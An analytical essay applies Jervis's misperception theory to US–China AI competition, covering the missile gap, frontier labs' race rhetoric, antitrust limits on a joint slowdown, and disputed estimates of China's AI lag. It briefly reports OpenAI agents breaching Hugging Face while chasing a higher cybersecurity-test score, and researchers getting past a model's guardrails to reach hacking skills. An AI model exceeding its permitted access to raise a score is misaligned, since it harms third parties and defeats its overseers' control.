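# The limits of Jervis's misperception theory for AI competition

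## What Jervis claimed and how the theory reached AI

In international relations, misperception theory explains conflict partly by the mistakes that national leaders make about one another. Its best-known theorist is Robert Jervis (1940–2021), an American political scientist at Columbia University. He set out the theory's core ideas in a research note, *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), expanded them in the book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and returned to them in *War and Misperception* (1988). By then he used "misperception" broadly, to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences, and misjudgments of how others will react to a policy.

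Writers on AI competition have borrowed from this work, mostly to warn that the United States and China may misread each other as they once misread other rivals. Applying it to AI needs some care, because Jervis wrote mainly about errors about rivals, and people can also be wrong about the technology. An error about the rival is a false belief about a competitor's capabilities, progress or intentions. An error about the technology is a false belief about what AI can do, how fast it will improve, how dangerous it is, or how much a lead is worth.

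### Seven of the fourteen hypotheses

Jervis drew his fourteen hypotheses from experimental psychology and diplomatic history, and about half of them matter for AI. Hypothesis 1, the most basic, is that people fit new information into their existing beliefs, and do so more when the information is ambiguous or they are confident in those beliefs. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the suits and colours reversed. Viewers needed longer to recognise a black diamond than a red one, and some at first took the odd cards for normal ones. Jervis did not think this foolish. He pointed out that Churchill, whose view of Hitler happened to be right, fitted each Nazi move into that view just as Chamberlain fitted it into his own.

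Jervis's Hypothesis 2 is that people err more often by being too closed to new information than by being too open to it. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande observed Neptune but took it for a star. When he noticed that it had shifted, he crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other, because he knew that stars do not shift like that. Jervis partly defends Lalande, because nobody could do science if they revised their theory after every stray reading.

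Jervis's Hypothesis 3 is that contrary evidence changes fewer minds when it arrives bit by bit than when it arrives all at once, because people can explain away each small piece. He gave no example of this, but one he used to support a different hypothesis comes close. As long as Hitler claimed only ethnically German areas, each demand fitted the theory that he wanted to unite the Germans. That theory failed only when he seized Czech territory.

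Hypothesis 4 holds that misperception is hardest to correct when the observer lacks the relevant concept altogether, as with China's picture of the West in the mid-nineteenth century. It is easier to correct when people know the concept but think it describes nothing real, and easiest when they accept the concept but see no present instance of it. The British appeasers, for example, knew that a leader like Napoleon was possible but did not think Hitler was one. Jervis added that total ignorance can still end quickly, because it produces responses so inappropriate that people learn from the failure.

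The remaining three hypotheses concern how leaders interpret a rival's conduct. Leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are (Hypothesis 8). When American troops advanced towards the Yalu River in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them and so would not intervene in self-defence. When they did intervene, American leaders, according to Jervis, attributed it to unremitting hostility. Leaders also see others as more centralised and coordinated than they are (Hypothesis 9), just as Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each think the other party is more disciplined. Finally, leaders attribute unwelcome acts to the other side's motives, but credit themselves when the other side does what they want (Hypothesis 11). Chamberlain, for example, missed that Hitler was acting partly on a belief that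 Britain was weak.

Jervis argued that leaders may do better to stay too suspicious than to correct for their bias. This is true when wrongly trusting a hostile state has a greater expected harm (probability times severity) than a needless arms cycle set off by misplaced suspicion. Some people expect AI to decide the balance of power, which makes the harm from misplaced trust look enormous. An argument for restraint based on Hypothesis 8 therefore has to address how severe that harm would be, as well as the bias.

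### Two models and the question of intentions

A security dilemma exists when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. In the spiral model, which builds on this dilemma, each side reads the other's defensive acts as hostile and responds with threats, which confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressor that believes its opponents are weak or irresolute and is encouraged by their concessions. According to a teaching handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, both models describe a state that adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply, but they differ on which policy backfires.

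An arms build-up frightens a fearful state and restrains a greedy one, so nobody can choose between the spiral and deterrence models on theoretical grounds. Jervis held that the spiral and deterrence theorists of the 1960s disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, rather than about values or method. He complained that the spiral theorists had assumed, on little or no evidence, that its aims were defensive.

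Rising hostility does not settle the matter either. American and Japanese threats escalated throughout the 1930s, but Jervis thought the escalation revealed a real conflict over China more than it created one. He advised looking for policies that would not fail disastrously if a guess about the other side's intentions was wrong, though he admitted that nobody had quite worked out how to do this. The political scientist Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complained that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral and that this stunted later research.

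### The limits Jervis set

Jervis put several fences around the theory, and later borrowers have not always noticed them.

Jervis concentrated on intentions, meaning roughly how a state would act across a wide range of circumstances. He knew that leaders also misjudge capabilities and consequences, and he thought those errors mattered more in 1914. He suspected that the misreadings of intentions in July of that year "were not crucial", since Germany would probably have fought anyway. But he thought the leaders might well have held back if they had known that the war would last four years and what it would bring.

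Jervis also warned that the findings of psychology apply to organisations "only with great care". Unlike a person, a ministry is made up of departments whose interests can shape its assessments. He wrote, for example, that the CIA had developed a picture of the Cold War that maximised the importance of espionage. The warning applies more strongly when companies build the technology, as they do with AI.

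Jervis also distinguished between misreading a state's aims and misreading its situation. A surprised government usually decides that it misjudged the other side's motives, when it may have missed the pressures the other side was under. Jervis thought it worth investigating whether errors about situations are more common than errors about aims.

Finally, he asked whether to judge a perception by its outcome or by the reasoning behind it. Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office was right about Hitler early on, but it isn't clear that he reasoned better or had more evidence than the officials who disagreed. Probabilistic predictions are even harder to judge, because if someone gives an event a 90 percent chance and it doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show that the judgment was bad.

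### The missile gap

The standard example of misjudging a rival is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the forecasts of late 1957 and the count for 1960. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the forecasts that American agencies made in 1960. The later figures come from an October 1963 estimate in the State Department records, and by then analysts could identify the launch sites.

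| Forecast made | For | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | – | 100 | 500 | 2 at year's end |
| 1960 | mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 launchers |
| 1960 | mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 105–120 launchers in October 1963 |

The correction came gradually, then quickly. The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960, but definitive proof came only with a mission in late 1961, as Day points out in *Of myths and missiles*. In early September 1961, a memorandum in the State Department records still reported agency figures running from "a few" to 125, and described the official range of 50 to 100 launchers as probably too high. New information then lowered the range to 10–25 in the revised estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). This sequence looks much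 like Hypothesis 3.

The revised 1961 estimate gave the Soviet Union 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, and analysts later settled on four. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, follow the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg in reporting that the 1961 estimate itself put the number of Soviet ICBMs at exactly four, against about forty American ones. On either figure, America had more.

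Some of this was probably misperception in Jervis's sense. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence and estimated the ICBMs more accurately because they started from different assumptions, as Hypothesis 1 would lead one to expect. But the Air Force gave the highest number in every row of the table, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest wherever they gave one, so organisational interests plausibly influenced the estimates too. The analysts come off better judged by process than by outcome, at least in the CIA's accounts, which defend the agency's own record. *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an internal talking paper, adds that they contributed to the crisis without causing it. It blames the impression that the Soviet surge in rocketry from the summer of 1957 made on analysts, politicians and the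 public.

### The German bomb

AI writers also tell an older story, about the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Belfield and Ruhl recount that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after Albert Speer and the physicists estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American output in 1944, although no other country was seriously racing to build a bomb.

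Yet Belfield and Ruhl also think that the scientists were right to push for the project in 1942, given what they knew. The perception fails when judged by outcome but passes when judged by process. Comparing pC with qD gives the same answer, because avoiding a Nazi monopoly on the bomb justified risking a great deal of wasted effort. Later events are more awkward for a theory of misperception. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because of this, but very few others did, and the work continued even after the error that had helped to start it was corrected.

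### From missiles to AI

Belfield and Ruhl applied both cases to AI. They argue that software is harder to verify than missiles and that AI advances are easier to fake (a point they take from the engineer Missy Cummings), so a state may rush to pursue a capability that its rival does not have and perhaps nobody can build. They expected talk of an "AI gap" with China to work as the missile gap had, and held that in 2022 the United States and its allies were well ahead in chips, research and talent. The article's two well-chosen cases serve as a caution, but they cannot show how often states that think they are in a race are mistaken. *Are you really in a race?*, a longer essay on the same cases, extends the warning to an illusory "AGI gap". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

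Other writers came to AI through the security dilemma. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, argued that AI adds two uncertainties to great-power rivalry, over how armies will use it and over how powerful it will become. He predicted that separating the American and Chinese technology sectors would make things worse, because each side learns what the other can do partly through open markets. The second uncertainty is about the technology itself, although Meserole treats it as a reason to fear the rival.

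Kot's Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), is the fullest treatment among the 2025 and 2026 works that apply Jervis by name to AI competition. Kot takes the security dilemma from a 1978 article by Jervis and asks how easily one state can tell another's civilian technology from its military technology. That depends partly on the technology and partly on the country, including how much control the state has over private firms and how closely civilian and military industry are linked. As Beijing brought private firms, the state and the military closer together, Washington found it harder to approve exports for civilian users only, and it imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022.

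Kot's model assumes rational states. A security dilemma requires uncertainty, but it can unfold entirely without misperception. Showing misperception here would require separate evidence that Washington overestimated how tightly Beijing directs Chinese companies, as Hypothesis 9 would predict.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) also cites Jervis, but it studies language models in simulated nuclear crises, not competition over AI. The models misjudged their opponents in consistent ways.

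Several recent predictions concern what people believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike made possible by AGI could provoke a preventive attack even if no such strike were feasible. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the long ambiguous period before AGI and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies the spiral argument to rhetoric, arguing that talk of a race justifies the conduct that creates the insecurity.

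Whether the spiral model fits still depends on what China wants, and the old dispute has resumed over that question. Scobell and He (2026), writing about Chinese strategy in general, think China's leaders are driven by fear that the United States means to break up the country and end Communist Party rule. In an essay on the AI race, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, takes the deterrence side, arguing that Washington was "far too slow" to accept that China's aims are revisionist. A commentary at China-US Focus fits neither model neatly, because its author thinks both countries want more than the status quo in military AI.

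Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a different kind of error, which better intelligence about Beijing's intentions would not correct. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction. In the terms of Hypothesis 4, these policymakers know the concept but think it describes nothing real. Leaders who think this way will underrate the danger of losing control of AI, but for the same reason they are less likely to start a preventive war over it.

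## When companies rather than states build the technology

The claim that the United States misperceives China conflates several perceptions. In the missile gap, one government was guessing about weapons that another government built. With AI, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, make many of the decisions. These companies form views of one another, and governments form views of them. There are four kinds of perception here, and each informs a different decision.

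| Who perceives | Whom | What they decide on the strength of it |
|---|---|---|
| A government | A foreign government | Military plans, broad export controls, whether to negotiate |
| A government | Foreign companies | Which firms may buy chips |
| A government | Its own companies | Regulation, contracts, antitrust policy |
| A company | Another company | When to train and release models, how long to test them |

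An American can be right about one Chinese actor and wrong about another. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Beijing is not racing for AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. "China is racing to AGI" may therefore be roughly true of some Chinese companies and false of the Chinese state.

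The country-wide chip controls that Kot describes also made mistakes about individual Chinese firms matter less than they did when Washington judged buyers one at a time. Mistakes about how far Beijing controls its firms, which Hypothesis 9 predicts, now matter more.

Officials also have to judge their own country's companies, sometimes before they can judge the rival. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Jervis's Hypothesis 10 describes a related mistake, in which a state hears mostly from another state's foreign office and so takes that office's position for the whole government's. In 1918 the Allies misjudged Japan's plans for Siberia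 partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to Foreign Minister Motono, who was in the minority. Officials run a similar risk when they learn about Chinese AI mainly from American executives, who have a commercial interest in what the officials conclude.

The last row gets the least attention in writing on the United States and China, but it may matter most for safety testing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that AI executives often cite China as the reason they cannot stop, but the strongest pressure on them since ChatGPT seems to come from one another. Companies also watch foreign competitors. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that his company had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer for over a year, and that DeepSeek's future depended on how many chips it could get.

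### Misperception without states

Little of the psychology in Jervis's theory depends on the actor being a state. He based much of it on experiments with individuals, and he also drew on a study of business executives. Dearborn and Simon (1958) gave executives from sales, production, accounting and other divisions the same hypothetical data and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. Their answers heavily reflected their own departments. Jervis also noted that the error in Hypothesis 9 occurs in labour disputes, where each side tends to think the other takes orders from above, from the union's international office or the company's headquarters.

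Management scholars have studied how firms misjudge their competitors. *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis* (Zajac and Bazerman, 1991), a theoretical paper, argued that firms overbuild capacity, enter crowded markets and overpay for acquisitions partly because they fail to think through what their competitors will do. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) tested the idea about crowded markets in a laboratory.

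In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of successful entrants. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If five more people entered than the market had room for, the entrants as a group made nothing. Chance set the rankings in some rounds, and scores on a test of skill set them in others. More people entered when skill counted, and the increase was larger among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would count.

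The players also forecast how many others would enter. If blind spots had caused the crowding, these forecasts should have been too low, but mostly they weren't. Many entrants expected the group as a whole to lose money and entered because they overestimated how well they would do against the others. The volunteers also seem to have forgotten that their opponents had volunteered for the same reason.

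*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that each AI developer may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They cannot all be right, and better intelligence about competitors' release dates would not correct the mistake, because it lies partly in each company's opinion of itself.

Companies and governments decide in groups, and groups might cancel out their members' errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large-scale group experiments on foreign policy choices. They studied three biases: discounting a proposal because an adversary made it, assuming that harm was deliberate, and taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did, whether one member was in charge or all had an equal say,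 and diverse groups were no less biased. This makes it easier to apply the psychology to boardrooms. But it doesn't resolve all of Jervis's concerns about organisations, because an experimental group has no budget or institutional mission to protect, as the CIA had.

The perceiver can also be an AI model. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne had three language models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, they forecast the opponent's next move on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's forecasts were on average 43 points too low, so it expected more restraint than it met. Gemini 3 Flash's were on average 55 points too high, and Claude Sonnet 4's were close to unbiased. Only Gemini's error clearly fits Jervis's Hypothesis 8, that leaders see others as more hostile than they are. The simulations suggest that Jervis's categories can describe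 a machine's mistakes, but they provide little evidence about companies, since the models were all playing heads of state.

### Belief or sales pitch

Company executives' statements reveal less about their beliefs than political leaders' statements do. Jervis acknowledged in a footnote that political leaders may express fewer doubts than they have, though he thought this only partly explained their rigidity. Executives also speak to investors, customers and regulators, and claiming that a dangerous rival is close behind can help them with all three. They also know more about their domestic competitors than Cold War ministries knew about rival states. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, for instance, and American developers depend on many of the same chip suppliers. Honest ignorance is therefore a weaker explanation for what companies say about each other, at least within one country.

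Transformer traces how the race argument spread in Washington after China published a national AI plan in 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a defence contractor that won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

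The same premise has supported opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The policy can also stay the same when the premise changes. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the close race showed Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on voluntary model reviews because "we're leading China", as the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes him in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. If officials can cite either a narrow lead or a comfortable one to argue against oversight, their beliefs about the size of the lead are probably not the reason for the policy.

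This is decent evidence of motivated argument but weaker evidence of lying. Transformer concedes that some advocates of the race story are true believers, and the executives in Dearborn and Simon's study presumably meant what they said about their company's needs. A better test of sincerity is whether speakers give anything up by acting on their beliefs. Tarun Chhabra (2025), a former Biden adviser speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that the company had stopped serving firms anywhere in the world with majority owners from restricted regions such as China. Giving up that revenue is some evidence of sincerity, although in the same testimony he asked for chip controls that would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

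Calls to slow down attract the same suspicion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic proposed pacing AI development while it was leading the field, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a $30 trillion market. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise treats Amodei's safety proposals partly as a way to strengthen the company's position. Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to favour rules that burden the largest developers and spare smaller ones (Fortune, 2026).

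The competition may still be real. Anthropic argues that its outcome will decide who sets the rules for AI by 2028. Democracies will set them if America protects its advantage in computing power, the company says, and China possibly will if it doesn't. Anthropic has an interest in the matter but could still be right, and a lobbyist's exaggeration doesn't settle how dangerous the rival is.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, agrees that the United States and China are competing over AI but disputes that they are in a single race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argued that the two countries are on different paths and competing along several dimensions, including the most advanced models, the spread of each side's technology abroad, and the use of AI in robots and factories. Each could end up ahead in different areas. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at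 least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. If Kahl is right, Americans who assume that Beijing shares their goal are misjudging its intentions, though the two countries would still have plenty to compete over if that error were corrected.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks the race story does harm whatever its origins. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* argues that it hides how much the United States and China share supply chains, talent and research, and leads policymakers to read even precautions as offensive moves. This is the spiral model, but Xiao adds a danger particular to AI: one side may mistake a system's failure for a deliberate attack. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to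 score higher on a cybersecurity test. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have had to work out whether the breach was a US government operation, a company's decision or an accident.

### Why companies cannot simply talk

A common remedy for misperception is to talk to the other side. Governments have practice at this, as Washington and Moscow did with hotlines and arms control agreements. The Center for American Progress (2026) described plans for American and Chinese officials to discuss AI in September 2026, but noted a report denying those plans. Companies that talk to their rivals about slowing down may face antitrust cases.

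How much talks between the companies would help depends on why they keep racing. Axios describes them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, so even perfect knowledge of the others would not change its choice. But Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company with that preference keeps going only because it doubts that the others would stop, so a false belief that they would cheat could keep everyone racing.

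American antitrust law makes that doubt hard to remove. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause could look like one of these. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more believable, but they would also help prove that an agreement existed. A company that acts alone makes no agreement, so Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, which Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), avoids this problem.

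Safety might not work as a defence to an antitrust claim. When a society of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more charitably, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

The first public attempt to agree on a slower pace led to a lawsuit within days. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued them, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down.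 Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to a July statement in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs do not object to one company slowing down by itself. Their claim may well fail, but it shows that plaintiffs can cite a company's public reassurance to its rivals as evidence against it.

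Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as an attempt to shut out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

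Lawyers disagree about how much of this is necessary. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint testing and information sharing. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, replied that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can probably compare safety tests at modest legal risk. Promising one another to slow down is riskier, but that is the assurance a company in Anthropic's stated position is waiting for.

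### The case that states still decide

One could still argue that governments' perceptions matter most. Export controls largely determine which chips Chinese developers can buy, and by Amodei's own account chips determine whether DeepSeek stays near the frontier. Only governments can set these controls. Washington tightened them in October 2022 and loosened them in December 2025, when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers.

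Governments can also intervene in the companies directly. In June 2026, according to the American think tank CFR, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Anthropic had also reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. If governments go further and take control of the laboratories, the first row of the table will matter most again. Ferguson sees two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and expects a détente between the superpowers would also ease the pressure on the companies.

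So far, Washington has mostly set limits and let the companies choose within them. The order Trump signed in June 2026 only asks some developers to submit powerful new models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Companies still largely decide how long to test a model and whether to train the next one. The government may have the most influence over relations between the companies through antitrust law, because only it can give them clear permission to coordinate a slowdown. Whether it does so depends partly on what officials believe about the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

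## When nobody has a sure measure of capability

Officials who distrust AI companies' claims can try to check the models themselves, but it is hard to say what they should check. In the missile gap, analysts could eventually count the Soviet launchers and see that the forecasts had been far too high. Misperception is only possible when there is a fact of this kind to get wrong. "China is six months behind in AI" might be true of mathematics but not hacking, or of the models that companies sell but not the ones they keep to themselves.

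### From a trained model to a claim about it

Error can enter a claim about AI at every step, beginning with training. Because developers train a model on vast amounts of text and reward it for completing tasks, rather than programming each skill, they have to test it to find out what it has learned. They find only the skills that someone thinks to test for. In 2026 Anthropic put guardrails on its public model Fable to keep users from reaching the hacking skills of Mythos, the restricted model that underlies it. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at Amazon got past the guardrails and exposed those skills. Anthropic knew that Mythos could hack, but it apparently learned from outsiders how much of that ability Fable's users could reach.

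Testers then have to bring out the model's abilities with prompts, tools and extra training, a process called elicitation. Even small changes to a prompt can affect scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gives an example in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that the company supplied, which did little more than ask for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and a rival who is better at it may find abilities that the developer missed.

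Benchmark scores also depend on what counts as success. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As they report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each stage of an attack on software inside the Chrome browser. But K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. That failure is more informative than the 32 percent score about whether K3 can take over a computer.

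Two testers can also get different scores from the same model on the same test. CAISI says its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and the amount of text a model may produce.

Developers also choose which scores to publish. By DeepSeek's account, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) ran benchmarks that it had committed to in advance, some of them private, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 96. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The choice of tests alone could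 make an eight-month gap look like a two-month one. These results don't show that DeepSeek faked anything, and CAISI reproduced its GPQA score.

Someone still has to infer from the scores what the model could do outside the tests. UK AISI and CAISI also tried K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two strongest models tested earlier. One success shows that the attack is possible, but a commander would need a model that works nearly every time. The network also had no active defenders, the testers had built in a path for the attacker, and the test did not penalize K3 for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but this doesn't show that it could attack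 military networks.

The inference to military use takes even more steps, and outsiders can check fewer of them. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states might go to war, each expecting to win, and that one might not know the other's hackers had already compromised its systems.

### How far behind is China?

The gap between American and Chinese models is probably the most quoted number in the debate about AI competition. CAISI and the research organisation Epoch AI both measure it in months but calculate it differently.

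CAISI borrows a method from educational testing. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability, θ, and each question a single level of difficulty, δ. The model answers correctly with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty therefore has an even chance of answering correctly. CAISI estimated these levels from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looked for the American model that V4 Pro most resembled. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about fourteen times V4 Pro's.

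The estimate's weak point is that it reduces ability to a single level. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind on PortBench, so weighting the five subjects differently would produce a different gap in months. The published margin of error, 28 points either way, doesn't include this uncertainty.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it measures how long ago the leading American model was last at or below the level of the best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is also a rough guide to the Chinese gap.

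According to another Epoch AI page, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months, not four. The eight-point and four-month figures can both be right, because progress comes in jumps. Just after a big American release, Chinese models may be many points behind even though they were level with American ones a few weeks earlier. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare the two countries' trend lines, which smooths out the jumps but may hide a real break in the trend.

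Estimates of the lag in hacking are lower. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, spring 2026 | V4 Pro, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, on five subjects | about 8 months |
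| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models, daily average | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, average | 4 months |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. But the size of the gap depends on the test. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 34 on PortBench. When every good model scores above 90 percent on a test, a small difference in scores is a poor measure of the difference in ability.

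A better estimate of the current gap between American and Chinese models might not help a government or company decide whether to slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that the decision depends on how large the gap would be after a slowdown. Chinese models get some of their ability from domestic chips, talent and data, and some from American sources, including smuggled chips and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). No benchmark measures the American share, but if it is large, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did.

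### Cummings and the value of seeming strong

If capability is this hard to verify, a country might gain by pretending to have it. Missy Cummings argued this in a 2020 essay for Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. During the Cold War, she wrote, a navy could show its progress by sending ships to foreign ports. AI is software, and an audience at a demonstration can't easily tell whether the machine or people behind the scenes are doing the work. A state that fakes a capability well could lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to copy something that may be impossible to build.

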